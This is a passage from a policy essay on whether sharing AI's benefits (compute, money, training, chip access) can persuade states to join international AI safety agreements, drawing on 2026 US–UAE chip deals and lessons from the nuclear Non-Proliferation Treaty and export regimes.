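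- **Access to finished systems.** Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries and open models would all widen access without requiring each country to develop its own systems. In January 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Regional pricing would help, but users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.
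- **The money that AI earns.** Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Recipients could spend the money on whatever they needed most.

All three benefits depend on basic infrastructure. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and a study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47 percent of city residents were online, compared with 12 percent of rural residents. Where countries lack this infrastructure, a designer may have to offer cables and electricity before AI models.

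The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* develops the geopolitical motive into a strategy for the United States. It proposes two uses for shared benefits. The first is to recruit states to a coalition on safe AI. For example, allies might receive monitored access to unreleased American models in return for acting at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. The second is to secure the American lead, so that the leading project could slow down for safety work without falling behind. The United States could offer money and protection to states in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, in exchange for secure supplies and stronger export controls. It could also offer rivals defensive AI tools if they credibly promised to stop some high-risk development.

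The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which largely preserves the balance of power, from power-sharing, which changes it. A state asked to give up its frontier AI programme might demand power-sharing, such as a say in how the United States uses its most advanced models. If China stopped its most advanced work in return for money, it would still have to worry that the United States would keep the technology and stop paying.

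To make such promises believable, the essay recommends outside verification, small, reversible first steps, and valuable assets held in escrow that a defector would lose. But it warns that these tools might eventually fail, because a country with a large enough AI advantage could break its promises and lose little. Other countries might foresee this and refuse even a deal they would like. If that is right, negotiators should try to settle the largest bargains before one country gets that far ahead.

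Ho and colleagues proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or distribute advanced AI to share its benefits. It was modeled partly on Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. The Collaborative would help underserved societies and could also serve safety goals. They considered it "more speculative" that access to the technology would encourage states to join a system of rules. They worried that general-purpose models might be too dangerous to distribute widely, and that many societies would struggle to use them.

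The proposal also assigns the benefits and the rules to different organisations, because a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and monitor compliance. If states could join the Collaborative alone, they could take the benefits without accepting any safety rules, as X and Y did when the bodies were separate. The two organisations would need to link their memberships to influence participation.

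### The case for sharing without conditions

Many supporters of benefit-sharing see it as a response to need rather than as a bargain. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and at the current rate of improvement, 590 million still will in 2030. AI could improve health care, farming and schooling for many of them. It could also hurt countries that had no part in building it, by automating the labour-intensive work where they now have an advantage. On this view, those countries have a claim to a share of the gains whether or not their governments sign a treaty.

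Supporters of self-determination add that conditions can defeat the purpose of sharing. A country that can use foreign compute only under foreign supervision has not gained control of its technology, and it may have had no say in the rules it is asked to accept. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report which found that 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

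In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) question the term "benefit-sharing". They argue that "sharing" may disguise dependency and that "benefits" hides the extraction behind the profits. They expect sharing on its present course to reinforce the power of the United States and China, because other countries must choose a supplier from one or the other. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. They concede that a strategy built around American interests might bring quicker progress, but think it would concentrate power further.

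They propose instead that recipient countries make demands together, led by a state with leverage. They suggest India, which they describe as the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. The proposal is more a research agenda than a worked-out plan, and they acknowledge that appeals to global justice barely influence decisions. Still, India is a sound suggestion because a large adopter has bargaining power.

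Fairness also matters in practice, because governments may refuse a package that appears to leave them better off if they regard its conditions as unjust. One answer is to give some benefits to everyone, such as weather warnings, internet infrastructure and health tools, and reserve advanced compute for members. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting on low-risk help of this kind immediately. Offering it to nonmembers would probably do little to reduce a safety body's leverage over the states whose restraint matters most.

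### Proliferation and dependency

Critics of benefit-sharing worry that it will put dangerous tools in more hands. A recipient could use shared AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a provider cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. Sharing technology could also intensify competition. In some models of AI races, narrowing the gap can lead a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have skipped.

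Sharing AI can help recipients catch up at the frontier, so the usual proposal is to share it in ways that leave the provider in control. A cloud company, for example, can check whether a customer is training a high-risk model. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a provider could also offer models built for one purpose, filter their answers, limit their speed, or share systems one to three generations behind the best. Money and finished medical products avoid most of the problem because they do not help recipients catch up.

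These replies work much better for hosted services than for chips or downloaded models. Controls built into chips might narrow that difference, but Dennis and colleagues say such controls need much more research. The safest offers may also be the least attractive. A state has little reason to accept inspections in return for an old, filtered model if it can download a better one.

The dependency objection is that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services, and the provider could later threaten to cut it off unless it changed some unrelated policy. Dennis and colleagues describe a second form of coercion, in which a powerful state first restricts a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to lift the restriction in return for something. The recipient appears to benefit but only recovers what it would have had anyway.

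Defenders of sharing reply that providers can bind themselves and that recipients can help design the arrangement. A body could require notice before any withdrawal, give recipients votes on the decision, and buy from several suppliers. Training reduces dependency more directly, since nobody can take skills back. But all these safeguards weaken the provider's ability to punish a member that breaks the safety rules, so a designer has to decide how much of that ability to give up in order to make membership acceptable.

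### What is on offer in 2026

China's most specific offer is education. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That averages 1,000 places a year, or ten per country each year if China divided them evenly among 100 countries. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reported 5,000 research projects instead, but the ministry is the better source on China's promise.

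Xi made the promise as China launched WAICO, but the ministry described it as help for developing countries, not for WAICO's members. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that China will also set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and promote its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries. Only ten of the 29 states that signed WAICO's agreement are African, so a centre for the whole African Union would serve many non-members. China was already running special AI courses for South-East Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries before the signing, according to an article published by the World Internet Conference (2026). These offers may create goodwill towards WAICO, but they give states little reason to join.

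The American offer is mainly commercial. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote "full-stack" export packages, in which companies sell chips, cloud services, models and applications together. Public finance for such sales started small. According to Dennis and colleagues, the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. A package could attract a state that wants a complete system, but the state has to pay for it.

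Individual states have gained much larger benefits through bilateral deals. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to invest in American data centres and align its security rules with those of the United States, and expected more AI chips in return. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, cited reports of a cap of 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42. Saudi Arabia was to get an initial 18,000. The US government later approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted by AGSI, a think tank on the Gulf.

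The United States eased its chip limits for the Emirates on 10 July 2026. News outlets reported that this followed Emirati support in the Iran conflict, but the war was only part of the stated reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in upgrading the country's general export status. It linked the AI chips to the 2025 agreement, under which the Emirates had reaffirmed their promise of matching investment in the United States.

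The easing was also narrower than some headlines suggested. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule published in the Federal Register, still requires a licence for advanced chips unless they are for the Emirati government or an approved company. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The two Emirati firms, G42 and Core42, must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval.

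The gains for the United States are less clear. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The rule also removed limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because the United States had set those limits through licences that many buyers no longer need. The ownership deadline may give Washington more oversight of G42, but the investment promise was not new. Leber and colleagues expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar terms.

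### Why benefits available elsewhere are weak inducements

Suppose joining a safety body would give state X benefits worth 5 and subject it to safety rules that impose a burden of 3. X would join. If a bilateral deal already gives X benefits worth 3 of that 5, joining adds only 2, which is less than the burden of the rules, so X stays out even though the body's offer hasn't changed.

The Emirates, for example, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, four months after the July rule. The declaration's sponsors could not have offered the Emirati government licence-free chips as a reward for signing, because it already had them. They could have hinted that refusing to sign would put those chips at risk, but that would have been a threat rather than a reward.

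Chips are an even weaker inducement for many other countries. According to the Federal Register notice, the United States currently enforces its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in or owned from some of them. A state outside those groups gains nothing from a promise of licence-free chips, although it might value a guaranteed place in the queue or a lower price. New restrictions on non-members would make the promise more valuable, but would also be a form of the coercion Dennis and colleagues describe.

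Open-weight models also limit what a body can offer, since no government has to agree to share them. Dennis and colleagues reported that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described as matching the top American ones. Closed models have improved since, but a body that offers access to them may be offering a lead of only months. That lead could still matter in fields such as cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

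Countries can download open models for free, but they need hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to fit in the memory of any single AI chip, so a country needs a cluster of advanced chips to use it. Open models therefore make access to closed models less attractive as a membership benefit and hosted compute more attractive. They also make hosted compute riskier to share, because a recipient can run an open model without the safeguards that a closed model's developer would apply.

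### What it would cost

Curl compared the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost each year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, spends about $10 million a year, and the governments behind the International Space Station spend about $3 billion a year.

| Function of the AI organisation | Estimated annual cost |
|---|---|
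| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Benefit-sharing | $1 billion to $10 billion |

The benefits could therefore cost many times as much as the rules they are meant to support. Curl's estimate for benefit-sharing is based on global health funds, which buy expensive medical supplies. He thought subsidising or adapting AI models could be much cheaper, but building internet infrastructure would quickly raise the total.

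Even a body with a billion dollars a year could give each of a hundred states only $10 million. By comparison, the Allen Institute for AI, a single American research organisation, spends about $30 million a year on computing. A body that wanted to change states' decisions about joining might do better to give $50 million each to the twenty states whose membership mattered most, though the other eighty would probably object.

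The source of the money affects whether states believe the offer. More than three-quarters of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw at any time. Curl recommends that an AI organisation be able to perform its core functions without such contributions. For a body that uses benefits to attract members, providing those benefits is a core function, so it needs secure funding. Fees for the body's services would not be enough. Curl estimates that auditing the roughly 45 companies able to build their own foundation models could raise about $10 million a year, or 1 percent of the lowest estimate of what benefit-sharing would cost.

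Governments would have to provide most of the rest. Curl suggests charging members according to how much they gain, as the World Trade Organization does by using each member's share of trade. That makes sense when all members want the same service. But when the benefits are meant to persuade states to accept restraints, such a charge would take back part of the benefit from the states the body was trying to attract. A charge based on each country's AI revenue or computing capacity would avoid this, but the United States and China would pay most of it, and they would also bear most of the safety restrictions.

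## Learning from the nuclear bargain of technology for restraint

The closest precedent for trading technology for restraint is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and now has about 190 members. It recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and the rest have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they receive benefits largely through other institutions, which have their own members and conditions.

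### How the institutions interlock

Four of the treaty's articles set out the bargain. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III also bars every member from exporting nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover it. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help others develop it if they can. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though in practice this applies to the five with nuclear weapons.

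Many non-nuclear states thought the exchange unequal. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. The disarmament commitment in Article VI has remained the biggest grievance. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never delivered the promised disarmament and that members have quarrelled over it at every review conference.

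The IAEA is eleven years older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. The agency also provides training and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, crop research and power planning through its technical cooperation programme.

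That programme gives states little reason to join the NPT, because membership of the IAEA is separate from membership of the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA and can apply for its help, although none has joined the NPT. NPT members must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but they need not join the agency.

Exporters created a stronger link between nuclear trade and safeguards after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which keeps a list of items that its members will sell only on agreed conditions. At first they required safeguards only on what they sold, so a buyer outside the treaty could run an inspected foreign reactor beside an uninspected one of its own. In 1992 the group began to require full-scope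 safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities, for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states.

Requiring full-scope safeguards for nuclear trade comes close to requiring NPT membership, since nearly all states with such safeguards are treaty members. But a state can meet the requirement by accepting inspections without joining the treaty. Argentina and Brazil signed a joint agreement with the IAEA in 1991 that opened all their nuclear activities to inspection, before either had joined the NPT.

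The seller's government can add its own terms. American law has required full-scope safeguards of buyers without nuclear weapons since 1978. The NSG adopted the same requirement in 1992, which Scheinman (2021) credits to American diplomatic pressure.

### One state's path to a reactor

The United Arab Emirates met all these conditions in turn, over more than forty years.

| Year | What the Emirates did | How the step depended on other bodies |
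|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Joined the IAEA | It did not require the NPT |
| 1995 | Joined the NPT | It did not require IAEA membership |
| 2003 | Brought a full-scope safeguards agreement into force | Article III of the NPT required one with the IAEA |
| 2009 | Concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States | US law required IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities |
| 2009 | Ordered four reactors from South Korea | NSG rules required the same safeguards, and the design contained American technology |
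| 2010 | Brought into force an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access | The US agreement required it before American exports could begin |
| 2020 | Connected the first reactor to the grid | IAEA inspectors monitor its fuel |

In the American agreement, the Emirates also gave up enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. The NPT does not require this. Officials came to call such terms the "Gold Standard", but the United States has not demanded them of every country. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, concluded that American policy on fuel-making had not been consistent. The Emirates secured the right to ask for equal terms if Washington gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal.

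The Emirates did not announce a nuclear power policy until 2008, so reactors were probably not why they joined the NPT in 1995. Joining gave them the option to buy reactors later and required little of a country with no weapons programme. For someone designing AI governance institutions, the more useful feature is that the treaty, the exporters' group and the American government all relied on one set of inspections, so none of them had to build its own.

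### Different terms for different states

Verdier sorts the non-nuclear states into three groups according to how much they would lose by giving up nuclear weapons. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours, and he thinks they would have joined for much less than the treaty offered. A middle group, including South Korea and Taiwan, needed a private deal or a threat from a superpower. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted more than the nuclear powers were willing to give and stayed out.

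His model shows why uniform terms would not have worked. Two rival states each decide whether to arm. A state gains z by being the only one with the bomb and loses z by being the only one without it, so z measures how serious the rivalry is. Building the bomb costs c. The nuclear powers offer a benefit a for joining and threaten a penalty d for staying out. If the rival refuses to join, joining is worth a − z and refusing is worth −c − d. If the rival joins, joining is worth a and refusing is worth z − c − d. Either way, the state joins if

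a ≥ z − c − d

Suppose c is 4 and d is 2. A state with a mild rivalry, z = 7, needs a benefit of 1. A state with z = 10 needs 4, and a state with z = 20 needs 14. A treaty that gave all three the same benefit would have to offer 14 each, or 42 in total. Giving each state only what it needed would take 19. If each state's restraint is worth 10 to the nuclear powers, they do better to offer 1 to everyone in the treaty, add 3 for the second state in a private deal, and leave the third out. They could also negotiate with each state separately, but with more than a hundred states that would take a lot of time and effort.

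A state that joins might still cheat. If q is the chance that a cheater escapes detection and each state gets only the benefit it needs, the penalty for cheating must be at least

(z − c) × q/(1 − q) + d

For the state with z = 10, that figure is 8 when half of cheaters escape and 26 when four in five do. Weak inspections therefore make states with serious rivalries harder to include, and the nuclear powers will leave more of them out.

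Verdier tested the model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. He estimated how much each factor raised or lowered the rate at which the remaining countries ratified. The table gives results from a version covering 157 countries and 151 ratifications.

| Factor | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union | +71% |
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
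| Membership of the Rio Pact, the US alliance with Latin America | −57% |
| Income per head one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |
| US aid per head one standard deviation above average | +4% |

If one in ten countries without a guarantee ratified in a given year, about one in six comparable countries with one would have. Richer and larger countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, ratified later. The number of countries already in the treaty made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that states joined mainly to conform. *Leaders and Laggards*, a 2004 working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar on who signed and when, had also emphasised security and economic motives.

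The result for guarantees is less solid than it looks. It became statistically significant only after Verdier separated out the Rio Pact countries, and he had no ready explanation for why they differed. They may have differed because Latin America had its own treaty against nuclear weapons from 1967, so the NPT added less there.

### Inducements, alliances and threats

Verdier's comparison of 71 percent with 4 percent suggests that alliances did more than aid to bring states into the NPT. But his model measures economic and military aid, not civilian nuclear assistance, so it cannot show how many states joined for the technology. Most of the alliance guarantees were also not rewards for joining. NATO's members had theirs before the treaty existed, and that protection reduced what they lost by forgoing nuclear weapons.

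Individual cases show more clearly what moved the states that could have built weapons. Sweden's prime minister told the United States in 1963 that his country could develop nuclear weapons quickly, did not want to, and would decide according to what West Germany did. For Sweden, the main benefit of a treaty was other countries' restraint. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, the United States threatened to stop deliveries to a reactor it was helping to build and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase. It had already ratified the NPT, so this is evidence about compliance more than about joining. After the Soviet Union broke up, American mediation and money helped persuade Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to give up the weapons left on their territory and join the treaty.

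The United States could threaten South Korea effectively because South Korea depended on it for both defence and fuel. Threatening to withhold civilian technology from a state that had come to rely on it seems to have mattered more than offering the technology as a reward for signing.

Verdier also argues that control over exports affected membership. From 1977 to 1991, the United States, Canada and Australia restricted sales, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build sensitive plants abroad. The NSG did not meet for thirteen years. In this period, countries ratified the NPT at about half the rate of the years before and after, and membership picked up again once the exporters had tightened their rules.

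The timing fits, but the Cold War ended in the same years, and the accessions that followed have other explanations too. South Africa joined in 1991, before the exporters required full-scope safeguards. Argentina and Brazil had already accepted full inspections when they joined in 1995 and 1998, so the new rule gave them no further reason to join. Verdier also contradicts himself on South Africa. He credits American diplomacy with an important role in its disarmament but later lists the country among those that received no incentives beyond the treaty's own.

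### Did membership reduce proliferation?

Few NPT members have sought nuclear weapons, but because of self-selection, that alone does not show that the treaty restrained them. States choose whether to join, and those that do not want the bomb are the most willing to promise not to build it.

Suppose 80 of 100 countries never want nuclear weapons, and all 80 join the treaty. Five of the other 20 also join, and each of the 20 has a 10 percent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, whether or not it is a member. The annual rate is then 10 percent outside the treaty and about 0.6 percent inside it. The treaty appears to cut the risk by a factor of seventeen but has changed nobody's behaviour.

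*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, distinguishes among the states that joined the treaty. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspections then stood in their way. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it. Researchers cannot tell these states apart from the record, because all of them have reason to claim they never wanted the bomb. Of the thirteen earlier statistical studies CSIS counts, six associated the NPT with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

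Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the problem in 2016. They estimated each country's chance of ratifying in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on that and other measures. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the comparison still depends on what researchers can observe. Two countries can look alike on paper when only one has a leader who secretly wants a bomb. In their own checks, Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

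The NPT therefore probably restrained some of its members, though the true effect may be smaller than a factor of six. But the finding does not show whether Article IV's offer of technology was the reason, since inspections, alliances and fear of punishment applied to the same states.

### Did civilian aid help weapons programmes?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found evidence that the benefits used to attract members also helped them build weapons, which would have undermined the bargain. Across more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for research reactors and the training of scientists, which exporters had often considered harmless.

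In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA itself. They found that countries receiving technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The agency also supports work such as radiotherapy and pest control, and the finding gives no reason to worry about those projects.

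Self-selection could exaggerate both results. A government that secretly plans to build a bomb has reason to ask for reactors and training first, so aid may result from that ambition rather than cause it. Exporters did not reliably screen out such governments. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little support for the idea that proliferation concerns determined who received civilian nuclear help.

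Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a civilian nuclear programme makes a state more capable of building weapons, but argues that it also exposes the state to political pressure that makes proliferation less likely. A secret weapons effort is easier to detect when foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies already watch the country's nuclear industry. Sanctions would also do that country more harm, because they could cripple its power stations.

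Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, because some forms of help give the supplier more lasting leverage than others. A country with imported reactors needs fuel and parts for decades, and the supplier can stop sending them, but it cannot take back the training it has given to physicists. Leverage also depends on the supplier's share of the market. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Miller warned that the decline of the American nuclear industry was leaving the United States with less to withhold. Russia now dominates reactor exports, and a customer that finds American terms too strict can buy from Russia instead.

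### Benefits without membership: India in 2008

In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, but the exemption allowed it to buy foreign reactors and fuel. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* recounts that the United States wanted a closer partnership with India and secured the exemption over some members' objections. Supporters argued that the deal would open more of India's civilian facilities to inspection. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight outside.

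India thus got the main benefit of Article IV without making the promise in Article II. This improved the outside option for India and for any state that thought it could win similar treatment. Pakistan asked for its own exemption and did not get one, but China sold it two more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them.

The damage to the treaty is harder to establish, because no member left over the exemption. Most members had no use for a bomb and no prospect of becoming as valuable to Washington as India was, so the precedent did little to change their choice. If India had remained excluded, it would probably still have kept its weapons, and inspectors would have seen fewer of its reactors.

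Exclusion had also hurt the exporters, who gave up sales and strained their relations with a large country of growing strategic importance. American governments had made exceptions before. The Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan full military aid. A designer who plans to deny benefits to non-members should therefore ask what the providers will lose by it in twenty years, and which non-member they will most want good relations with by then.

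The NSG decides by consensus, so any one member could have blocked the exemption, but none did. India applied for full membership in 2016 and has American support, but the same rule has allowed China to keep it out.

### A member that left: North Korea in 2003

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors. This was a clear case of benefit-bundling, but the reactors never arrived. North Korea delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. When inspectors then found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked for wider access, it announced that it would leave the treaty.

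The United States made a second offer, which persuaded North Korea to stay in the treaty. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. It did not receive those reactors either. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. According to the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, the United States and four other countries offered food and energy aid in talks between 2003 and 2009, but this did not end the programme.

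North Korea was the only member to leave the NPT in the treaty's first fifty years. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true only in a narrow sense, because North Korea separated plutonium while it was still a member.

North Korea had little to lose by leaving the treaty, because it traded little with the countries most likely to punish it and had never received the benefit that was supposed to make membership worthwhile. The treaty requires only three months' notice and does not make a departing state give up what it built as a member. Some exporters cover this gap in their own contracts. American nuclear agreements, for example, usually allow the United States to demand the return of what it supplied.

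### How far the analogy holds for AI

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from the IAEA and four other security arrangements: the START treaties between the United States and Russia, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They recommend strong verification, technical staff who can keep up with the field, and governing bodies that give leading AI states extra weight, as the IAEA's board does for advanced nuclear states. They also suggest sharing the benefits of AI to encourage participation, but they base this on what the agreements offer and did not test whether states joined because of those offers. Whether any of these lessons applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear technology.

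**Number of suppliers.** A handful of countries control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, so a suppliers' group for AI could start about as small as the NSG did. But the split among nuclear exporters after 1977 shows that conditions on supply have little effect when buyers can go elsewhere, and China is already a rival supplier of chips and models. Because open-weight models are available to members and non-members alike, an AI bargain modelled on the NSG would have to be based on access to computing power.

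Nuclear material is easier to track than AI models. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA estimates that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium. Large data centres are also conspicuous, and inspectors could count the chips in them. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy without anything going missing from an inventory. As training comes to require less computing power, a computing limit that catches every dangerous model today will also soon miss some.

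Even nuclear inspections have missed large programmes. Iraq's secret programme employed 7,000 people and escaped Western inspectors for nearly a decade. Iran's became public in 2002 because an opposition group exposed it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, has a worse record. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union belonged to the convention while running a weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, and the outside world learned its extent from defectors. AI probably falls between the two, with training runs closer to the nuclear case and copied models closer to the biological one. In Verdier's terms, q is higher for AI than for nuclear weapons, so an agreement would need heavier penalties for cheating or larger benefits for members. Wasil and colleagues suggest hardware that would alert an international authority to unauthorised code or networking,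 which would lower q if it worked.

Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A power reactor typically runs on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. A country can therefore have nuclear electricity without the means to make weapons material, as the United Arab Emirates does. But an AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help either defenders or attackers, and making it less useful for one purpose tends to make it less useful for the other. The closest substitute is to let a state use hosted models without being able to train or alter them. That restriction would be harder to maintain than the separation between reactor fuel and bomb material, and Fuhrmann's results suggest that even civilian nuclear aid contributed to weapons programs.

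Governments owned or tightly licensed most of the nuclear industry when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could promise access to it. By contrast, private companies hold the leading AI models and most of the data centres. A government that offered access to these as a membership benefit would need to buy it or pass a law requiring companies to provide it. A company excluded from a large market would lobby for an exemption like the one India received from nuclear export rules. Companies could also weaken the bargain by selling to non-members wherever the law allowed it.

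AI also lacks the shared inspections that the Emirates' reactor deal relied on. The United States makes access to chips conditional on security terms agreed with individual governments and companies, but each agreement needs its own checks. If several suppliers accepted the findings of one inspection body, a state could qualify with all of them at once. Accepting inspections would then be more valuable to the state, even if no supplier offered more chips.

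The most important difference is who has to show restraint. The NPT let five states keep their weapons and asked the others, most of which had no programme, not to start one. Many AI safety proposals ask the most of frontier states, which already have the technology. For the United States and China, the START treaties are therefore a better model than the NPT, because each side accepted limits and inspections in return for the other doing the same. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing from these treaties for an agreement between the two leading AI powers, but also describe how easily such an arrangement can break down. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended participation in the last of the treaties in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

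## Restricting trade with states that stay outside

Even if the United States and China limited each other's AI through a treaty modelled on START, other states could keep developing it. The two powers might try to get those states to join by restricting trade with any that refused, much as nuclear exporters have done. Such a restriction would be a non-member measure, meaning an import ban, tariff or export control that a state faces because it is outside an agreement.

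Measures against non-members make staying out less attractive, whereas benefits make joining more attractive. Suppose a state would lose 3 units by accepting safety rules. It would be willing to join if membership brought a benefit worth 3, or if an import ban would make it lose 3 by staying out. The benefit would leave the state no worse off than before the agreement existed, but the ban would leave it 3 worse off whether or not it joined, giving it more reason to feel coerced and to retaliate.

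Members have to provide a benefit when a state accepts it, whereas a trade ban harms them only when a state refuses to join and they lose trade with it. A threat that persuades states to join therefore does members little harm. But outsiders may not believe a threat that would badly hurt the states making it if they carried it out.

### The tipping point

Trade restrictions hurt outsiders more as membership grows, because each new member closes another market to them. Suppose ten identical states are considering a treaty, and each member loses 5 by complying. Each member's restraint gives every other state a gain of 1, whether or not that state joins, so the gain doesn't affect its decision. Members stop trading with non-members, and when two states stop trading, each loses 2.

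| Other states in the treaty | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 17 | 6 | Stay out |
| 5 | 13 | 10 | Stay out |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | Join |
| 9 | 5 | 18 | Join |

If seven states have joined, each has six fellow members and prefers to stay. The three outsiders also prefer to join, so the treaty grows to ten. If only five have joined, each member prefers to leave and the treaty collapses. With six members, the treaty could grow or collapse, depending on who moves first. With all ten inside, no state restricts trade and each ends at 9 − 5 = +4. With none inside, each ends at 0. Both outcomes are stable, although every state prefers full membership.

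More generally, with n states, a treaty cost of c and a loss of t when two states stop trading, a state joins if the number of other members is at least

(n − 1)/2 + c/(2t)

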